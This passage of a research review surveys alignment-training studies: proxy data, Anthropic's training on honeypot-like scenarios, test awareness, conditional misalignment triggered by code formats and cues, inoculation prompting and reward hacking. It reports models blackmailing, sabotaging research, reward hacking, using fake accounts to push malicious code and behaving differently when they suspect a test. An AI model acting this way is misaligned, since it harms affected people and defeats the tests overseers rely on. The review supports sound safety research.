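| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 but a much smaller one to Qwen3, for which the conversations already worked well. When Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, the documents let a model reach similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so more data of the same kind can sometimes make up for not having them.

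The content of the specification mattered too. Li and colleagues started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the original rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

The cheese experiment, in which the documents steered models towards affordable or American things, is less reliable than it first appeared. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could with six models. Documents in favour of American things can make a model more pro-American on their own, without affecting what it learns from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated

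effect = (T_both − T_cheese) − (T_documents − T_neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the value after each kind of training. The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also trains on cheese, and the second is their effect on a model that does not. Suppose the documents raise T by 0.30 with the cheese conversations and by 0.20 without them. Only 0.10 of the change then comes from the combination.

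Six of the twelve results (two for each model) were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the effect was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may be partly noise.

Baines and colleagues also tested the effect of such documents on an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules that never mention cost, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model given the profit documents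 chose profit 92% of the time.

This changed when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The second model chose profit only 46% of the time.

This is a warning about relying on documents, since real task data could easily contain 2% bad examples. It also suggests that a small proxy dataset could have a large effect when the rest of the training data fits both a good and a bad explanation, because a few examples that fit only the good one might determine which one the model learns. Much of the evidence for rapid spread fits this pattern. The secure code that repaired GPT-4o had no bad data alongside it, and the ordinary data in the beneficial traits experiment was not designed to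 teach misbehaviour. An exception is that Kaczér and colleagues got good results by mixing 5% ordinary answers into data that was consistently bad.

### Which properties of the data predict spread?

The clearest evidence is for coverage, which means including examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In another version of the voyage experiment, the documents described seven rules but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five rules fully, even without the documents. It followed the other two 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The documents helped less when they only described these two rules and did not include worked examples of them.

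Training a model on some rules can even make it follow others less often. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4 and described eight of its rules in documents. They then fine-tuned the models on code that demonstrated four of them. After 1,024 training examples, GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four rose from 75.8% to 91.2%, while its use of the other four fell from 74.6% to 49.6%. Similarly, proxy data that demonstrates honesty but never caution could make a model less cautious. However, both tasks are artificial, and most of the results come from a single training run.

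Training on descriptions alone has an even weaker effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on a similar number about AI systems that behave badly. Both were then taught to reason about mathematics and code. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but in situations less like them, the two did about equally well on most tests of conversation and, on average, on tests of agents. The documents were stories rather than explanations of the model's own specification, so the experiment did not directly test Li and colleagues' method.

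There is also good evidence that proxy data works better when it resembles the threatened situations. This explains the common-divisor result and why Bakman and colleagues needed examples about privacy. However, developers can choose similar data only for threats they have already thought of. When a developer such as Anthropic trains on scenarios that resemble its own safety tests, the model can also look safer than it is.

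The health result from Jagadeesh and colleagues shows that improvement can carry over between dissimilar subjects. Tests on different subjects may depend on the same trait. For example, a coding test that tempts a model to cheat and a medical question it cannot answer with certainty both require honesty. Across OpenAI's models, however, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107, so improvement on one test is little reason to expect improvement on another particular test.

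The effect of variety is harder to judge because almost no experiment changes only the variety of the data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) comes close, using guard models, which are classifiers that detect bad responses. It compares a single guard model trained on many kinds of failure with separate models each trained on one added kind. The more varied training consistently helped to detect scheming, but it had little effect, or even a negative one, on detecting some other failures. Classifiers may respond to variety differently from assistants, but this result is a reason to doubt that variety always helps.

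The kind of variety may matter more than the amount. *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes varying the decisions a model has to make from varying the contexts in which it makes them. By analogy, a network trained on forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, which lies between familiar examples, but may fail on a wooden fork with two tines, which differs from them in several ways at once. On this view, proxy data should include extreme decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model's own weights out of its developer's control, because adding everyday questions would not cover such cases, however many the developer added. The argument is reasonable, but the essay acknowledges that little research has tested it directly.

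The evidence that it matters who wrote the responses is weaker than the evidence for the other properties. The beneficial traits experiment is consistent with an advantage for the model's own responses, since reinforcement learning trains a model on them. But Kaczér and colleagues compared the two kinds directly and found that the model's own responses reduced misalignment no more than ready-made ones did.

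## What happened when Anthropic trained Claude on situations like its own safety tests?

A developer who wants proxy data to resemble the situations that matter can model that data on its own safety tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with two of the models it released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and compares this data with other kinds of alignment data. The models misbehaved after ordinary training, without anyone deliberately giving them bad task data, so the study is about gaps in alignment data rather than emergent misalignment.

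### The tests and their imitations

A honeypot evaluation puts a model in a staged scenario where it could misbehave and tests whether it does. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model with the goal of serving American interests answers a company's email. It learns that Kyle, an employee, is about to wipe it, that senior management has approved this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model could threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. In two other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three scenarios.

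To reduce this rate, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. A language model filtered out responses in which the assistant misbehaved, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens). Although the training situations were very like the tests, the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model, which scores Claude's answers during reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers think this model was bad at judging such situations.

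Better responses made a much larger difference. The researchers generated them with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up an assistant's role, then removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on the resulting responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts probably doesn't explain why the better responses worked.

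The assistant declined to misbehave with or without the added instructions, but it explained its reasons at greater length with them. Without them, the AI assessing boats spent most of its answer on its goals and rejected sabotage in a couple of sentences. With them, an assistant that had a chance to falsify performance data described its ethical obligations and planned to object openly to an unfair comparison. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training examples work better when they show admirable reasoning as well as good behaviour. But the instructions may also have changed what the assistant did, for instance by making it object more often, so comparing the two sets of responses doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

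### Advice to people with ethical dilemmas

The researchers also made a dataset much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice on whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The existing limit was set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a new limit alone, suggests finding out what went wrong then, and proposes automating only small, reversible measures.

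Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots about as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the final rate as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15 |
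| Test-like scenarios, improved responses | 30 million | about 3 |
| Test-like scenarios, improved responses | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues then tested the models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, an audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this held-out evaluation. The model trained on advice scored best overall for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like scenarios.

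A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the advice and the larger test-like dataset worked equally well. But after the test-like training, as with the capital-city corrections, the model might have scored well only because it had learned how to behave in honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but doesn't reduce it much. They still think it is sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak, where the developer wants to fix only the behaviour the test measures.

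### Is it the distance from the test or the quality of the answers?

The advice dataset covered a different subject from the test-like one, and its responses also went through more editing. Claude drafted a scenario from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and revised the prompt. It then wrote a response, guided by extra instructions in the system prompt. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow it more closely.

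The researchers left out some of these steps to see which mattered. When they skipped revising the prompts, the misbehaviour rate in the honeypots was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they skipped the final rewrite of the responses, it was 19%, little better than the original model's 22%. The conversations covered the same subject in every version, so most of the benefit depended on the rewritten responses.

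This makes the comparison with the test-like data harder to interpret. The best test-like responses also came from added instructions, but Kutasov and colleagues do not describe a similar final rewrite for them. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19% for advice and about 3% for test-like scenarios. The test-like dataset had about ten times as many tokens, which may account for some of the gap. But these figures are no evidence that advice is a better subject than test-like scenarios when the responses are of similar quality.

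The better audit score could therefore come from the advice being less similar to the tests, from the rewritten responses, or from both. Rewriting the test-like responses in the same way and repeating the audit would help separate these explanations. Even so, the audit shows that a large improvement on the honeypots need not carry over to a broader test.

### The released models

When *Teaching Claude Why* appeared in May 2026, Anthropic had trained only two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which had trained on the test-like scenarios.

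This matches the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because the released models also differ in size and in the rest of their training. From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic used documents about the constitution, high-quality answers to difficult questions and more varied reinforcement learning. Any of these could have improved behaviour outside the tests.

Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment tests. This is more informative than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, because Opus 4.5 was not trained on imitations of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result doesn't rule out harmful actions in scenarios their tests don't cover.

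### Gaps in coverage and habits from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour of the Claude 4 models. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, the misbehaviour might have spread from training meant to improve capabilities, or the alignment training might have failed to cover such situations. They favour the third. Almost all of the alignment data at the time consisted of ordinary conversations in which the assistant had no tools, whereas in the honeypots it was in charge of tasks such as managing email. They argue that a model with such a gap in its training falls back on habits from pretraining, so it treats the honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in science fiction might.

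They support this view with an experiment that varied the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the character Claude. However, it still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, so an unfamiliar name cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

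In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows the constitution. They then trained it on a general set of conversations so that it could act as an assistant. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, but the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained on the conversations alone. This result fits the explanation, though such stories could also improve a model whose misbehaviour had some other cause.

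A reinforcement learning experiment is further evidence against the other two explanations. If rewards encouraged misbehaviour, more reinforcement learning should have made it worse, but alignment improved even in the model trained without the special documents. The researchers ran this experiment mainly in environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of training for capabilities.

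Habits from pretraining explained little of the misalignment in the earlier experiments with bad advice, but those models had learned misbehaviour from their task data. Pretraining habits may matter more when the alignment data doesn't cover a situation, because the model then lacks clear guidance.

If poor coverage was the problem, developers might be able to fix some of it without writing new dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning environments where users made harmful requests or attempted jailbreaks. Most of these environments originally had a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied, complex system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never necessary or useful for the task.

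Mixing in these environments made honeypot scores improve faster during training. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misalignment substantial in its introduction, but its detailed results describe a small but significant improvement in the rate of progress. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The honeypots also had tools and detailed system prompts, so the new environments looked slightly more like the tests. Running the broader audit on these models would show whether the benefit extended beyond that format.

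### Do the effects of documents survive later training?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, a method similar to the model spec midtraining of Li and colleagues. Claude wrote the documents, which included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on a large collection that emphasised positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates are higher than Sonnet 4's because the researchers started from a base model that had received only a small amount of general conversation data.

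Models trained on documents recalled more facts about the constitution, and invented fewer, than models trained on conversations containing the same information. But the document-trained models did not fully adopt the constitution's values as their own. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and even Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

The researchers then tested whether later training would remove the benefit. They prepared four versions of a small Haiku-class model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three were trained on documents about the constitution before different kinds of fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, those three kept their advantage on questions about the constitution and on a light version of the audit.

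OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it trained one model on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved AIs. On conversation tests, both did at least as well as a third model trained on neither set. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every conversation test except blackmail. On tests outside the documents' subject, this later training had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

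The amount of data probably doesn't explain the different results. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, and Anthropic's largest collections were of similar size. But OpenAI's documents, unlike Anthropic's, did not explain the values of the model being trained. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, while Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour.

Anthropic's experiment was therefore an easier test of persistence, because the later training encouraged the same behavior as the documents. It shows that the two methods can work well together, but not that the benefits would last through long training on unrelated skills. Anthropic does report that its production models improved after it adopted these methods.

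The studies agree more closely on blackmail. OpenAI's model trained on good documents did better on its blackmail test than the one trained on bad documents, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. Some of the benefit Anthropic measured may therefore come from training on any documents about alignment, good or bad. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour could make a model more alert to it and so help it learn good behaviour later. They could also make a model more likely to recognise a test, and OpenAI did not control for this. Anthropic could check both possibilities by adding a model trained on equally long documents about badly behaved AIs and measuring how often each model recognises the tests.

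### Test awareness and later risk reports

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training on honeypots or superficially similar examples might make models better at recognising tests. This matters because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. The risk is greatest when the same process generates both the tests and the training examples, because they may then share features that real tasks lack. The argument is plausible, but Redwood Research offers no experiment to support it.

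The same article describes how a developer can train on a safety measure by mistake. A technical error gave the reward function access to Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good, which would make it less useful for detecting bad intentions. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

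Anthropic's risk reports discuss the possibility that training has spoiled its tests. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argued that there was little significant risk of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). But METR thought that test awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

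In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cited the alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely, but listed as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's argument and is not a new test of the models.

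In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic dismisses the problem too easily, because a company that knows what it will measure tends to score better on it even without training on the test. Claude raised a similar concern when it reviewed the risk assessment, and Anthropic included that review in the report.

This objection also applies to some extent to *Teaching Claude Why*. Its researchers tried many datasets and judged them largely by their honeypot scores. The advice data contained no honeypots, but a dataset chosen for lowering those scores may look better on the honeypots than on new tests. The audit is a useful check if the researchers did not also use it to choose among datasets.

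Tests of newer models suggest that awareness of being tested is increasing. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an analysis of the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little information about how this awareness changes behaviour. A model might refuse to blackmail someone because it suspects a test, or go along with blackmail because it thinks nobody involved is real. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

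One safety test shows why this is hard to resolve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

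By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward. It probably also applied them to Mythos 5. If so, they did not prevent misbehaviour in this kind of task. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or the models' awareness of the test.

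New honeypots can reveal problems that the old ones no longer detect. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original blackmail research, have since described four more kinds of failure in simulations with leading models. The models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached whistleblowers. But a new honeypot can also stop being useful if developers train on imitations of it.

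People outside the companies have little way of knowing when this has happened. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from published scores whether training has simply taught a model to game the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. For honeypots, companies could disclose which tests their training data resembled and how the models scored on unrelated tests before and after that training.

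## Can alignment data hide misalignment from the tests?

Proxy data can make a model look safer than it is even when the data contains nothing like Anthropic's imitation honeypots. If a model has learned to behave badly only when a conversation involves code, it will pass a test that contains no code. This is conditional misalignment, or bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models trained on a mix of good and bad data, on bad data followed by good, or with a prompt that excused the bad behaviour.

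### Poisonous fish recipes

The first experiment used the recipes described earlier, in which only the fish dishes are poisonous. A recipe for baked cod, for example, lists crushed oleander leaves among the herbs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then rewrote each of the eight standard questions to mention fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to both the original and the new version of each question.

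With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only to the fish versions of the questions. The rate was 8.7% for the fishing-trip question, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked for guest suggestions for a seafood dinner. The researchers selected these three questions to illustrate the effect, so the figures are not an average. GPT-4o also did as well as before on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so that test would not have revealed the misalignment either.

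GPT-4.1 misbehaved more on the fish questions, but it also misbehaved on several ordinary ones, even with only 10% poisonous recipes. A developer using the standard test would probably have noticed the problem in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-4o.

### Insecure code among good conversations

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with HHH conversations. They took the users' messages from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 write the final answers. They tested each model on the standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming, first as usual and then with a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string.

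| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard (%) | GPT-4o, code format (%) | GPT-4.1, standard (%) | GPT-4.1, code format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

On the standard test, 10% good data was enough to make both models look almost fully aligned. A developer who chose the mixture by that test would have had little reason to add more. But with the code format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a quarter of the questions, and raising the share of good data from 10% to 80% lowered that rate by less than 3 percentage points.

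Other reminders of code also increased misalignment, such as putting the question inside a template for a web application or, to a somewhat lesser extent, having the user claim to be a Python programmer. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model. When they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice, asking DeepSeek to explain things to a complete beginner brought out the misalignment.

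GPT-4o showed this sensitivity to code even without mixing. After training on insecure code alone, its misalignment was 20% on ordinary questions and 65% on prompts that resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and links bad behaviour to particular contexts. Good conversations counteract the general shift, but they contain no code, so they do little to weaken the link between code and bad behaviour. Mixing them in therefore makes the model safer, but it improves the test score much more than it improves behaviour around code.

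### Good examples after the bad ones

The third experiment gave a much better result. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples. Training on more HHH examples reduced misalignment in both tests. After 10,000 examples, the misalignment rate was close to zero on the standard test and 0.41% with the code format.

Little misalignment remained. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. Most of the misaligned answers were to two of the questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with good examples from another dataset, so it is probably real. But the good data removed almost all of the misalignment that these tests could detect.

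The order of the training data seems to matter more than the quantity. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so it makes up 37.5% of the training data when combined with 10,000 good examples. In the mixed runs, 20% insecure code still left a rate of 22.3% with the code format. One likely reason is that mixed training includes insecure code until the end, while later training on good data contains no insecure code to counteract it.

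### Context that appears only with bad answers

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested whether conditional misalignment also affects the mixing method that had worked so well for Kaczér and colleagues. They used the same 7B model, bad advice and source of ordinary answers, and added proxy data equal to 20% of the task data. They then asked the standard questions, each preceded by a sentence that describes a situation but doesn't ask for advice about it. For example, a user mentions changing the company's administrator passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck.

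The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Security, standard | Security, with sentence | Legal, standard | Legal, with sentence | Medical, standard | Medical, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
| With ordinary good examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
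| With ContextLift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Ordinary mixing reduced misalignment by 84% to 95% on the standard test, but only by 23% to 70% when the extra sentence was present. The true reductions with the sentence may be even smaller, because about 40% of the answers from the models without good data were incoherent, and leaving those out inflated the starting rates. A sentence about an everyday subject, such as labelling spice jars, had much less effect. After mixing, misalignment with such a sentence was 1.1% for the security model, 1.7% for the legal model and 11.7% for the medical one.

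Mai and Kaczér attribute the failure to a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but is not the one the developer intends. In the security data, every user who describes a security problem gets bad advice, and the ordinary good examples include no such users. The model can therefore fit both datasets by giving bad advice whenever a user describes a security problem, regardless of the request.

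ContextLift breaks this pattern without using more proxy data. It replaces half of the good examples with copies of the other half. Each copy keeps its good answer, but its prompt now begins or ends with a sentence from a random prompt in the task data. In one copy, a user who feels overwhelmed by security alerts asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are harmful or what subject they cover. The models still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of answers to new questions about the task subject, so the method did not work by stopping them from learning the task.

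Repeating the good examples without the extra sentence did not help, but adding sentences from everyday conversations reduced misalignment to 6.0% for security, 15.3% for legal and 22.3% for medical advice. The good examples apparently need to show users describing a situation before asking for something else, and they help more if the situation comes from the task data.

It is less clear how broad the remaining misbehaviour is. The researchers read the misaligned answers left after ContextLift and found that most responded to the extra sentence instead of the question. The model was giving the bad advice it had learned, on a subject the user had mentioned in passing. That is harmful, but closer to the task behaviour than a wish for power. The same confusion could explain some of the misaligned answers after ordinary mixing, which the researchers did not analyse in this way, but probably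 not all of them. With questions that could pass for requests for advice on the task subject excluded, the rates after ordinary mixing were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

The experiments also show that the effect depends on the model. Insecure code caused little misalignment in this Qwen model, with or without a reminder of code, so Mai and Kaczér could not reproduce that earlier result. They did reproduce the effect with poisonous fish recipes and with bad advice that made up only a tenth of the training data.

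### Triggers without any good data

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained only on bad data don't always misbehave everywhere, so conditional misalignment doesn't require good data. Saxena fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every training answer did so. When the training data lacked this instruction, the same kind of advice led the models to give misaligned answers to 9.5% to 23.5% of general questions.

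| Model | Tested without the instruction (%) | Tested with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 |

Adding an equal proportion of good medical advice made little difference. The rates were then 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

Instructions with similar wording also brought out misalignment. Qwen gave misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two rephrasings of the instruction, compared with 21.8% for the original. In another run, Saxena trained Qwen to begin every answer with "it looks like a duck". An instruction to begin with "it quacks like a duck" then brought out slightly more misalignment than the original phrase.

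The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time even without the instruction. Saxena suggests that ideas like risk and investment are too common in general knowledge for a model to keep the bad behaviour separate. The finance and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each comes from about 80 answers rather than the 400 described in the method. That would make them less precise than the medical rates.

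These results complicate the claim that mixing in good data hides misalignment, because a distinctive cue in every bad example can confine the misbehaviour to prompts containing that cue, even without good data. But Saxena's cue was an explicit instruction that a model could easily detect, and insecure code without such an instruction produced plenty of misalignment on ordinary questions. The common factor may be how easily the model can tell the bad examples from everything else. A conspicuous phrase can make this distinction easier to learn, and good data can make it more useful for fitting the training set.

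Inoculation prompting uses such a cue on purpose. The developer adds a prompt during training that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then removes it afterwards, hoping the behaviour will disappear too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt but misbehaved when given some harmless ones, including one that described it as "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts did not cause this misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

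The effect was smaller when the training responses came from the model itself. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then given the training prompt again, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had written the training responses, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

Two other studies found similar leaks. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's activations on it are closer to those on the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of inoculation that uses an invented token as the cue. Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still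 brought out the misbehaviour.

In one of the original control experiments, Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented questions to such models as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Giving an acceptable reason for the bad examples may confine the misbehaviour to similar contexts in some models without removing it.

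### Safety training that covered only conversations

The experiments so far used small datasets that researchers deliberately made bad. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic described a more realistic case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The models learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded. They also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work.

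The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. They tested the models on conversations and on agentic tasks, where the model takes actions with tools. The agentic tasks included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests. For example, if a model had misbehaved in 20% of those tests before safety training, it would still misbehave in up to 14% afterwards.

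Kutasov and colleagues later described a similar problem in the Claude 4 models, whose alignment data also consisted mostly of conversations without tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training was effective, which suggests that the main fault was the data's limited coverage. Inoculation prompting also worked much better than in the smaller experiments, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%. But those tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they may have missed some conditional misalignment. The models had also learned from their own responses and with written reasoning, both of which reduced the problem in the smaller experiments.

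It is uncertain how often other developers would see the same result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat the experiments with open models and training tools. The models consistently learned to reward hack, and some tests revealed severe misalignment, but the rates of misalignment were neither high nor consistent across models. The attempt could not use Claude or Anthropic's training environments, so it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

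### What a test can measure

A test that resembles the proxy data, even if only in format, mainly measures how well the model has fitted that data. The standard questions are short conversational prompts, and their length alone can affect the result. Most proxy data also consists of short conversations, so a model that has learned to behave well in short conversations will do well on both, even if it behaves badly when working with code or tools. A held-out evaluation should therefore differ from the proxy data in format as well as subject.

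The tests should also include prompts that resemble the task data, because the remaining misbehaviour is most likely to appear there. An average over ordinary use could easily miss it. Suppose 2% of requests ask for answers as code, and 22% of those answers are misaligned. If all other answers are fine, the overall rate is only 0.44%, but people who ask for answers as code would get a misaligned one about one time in five.

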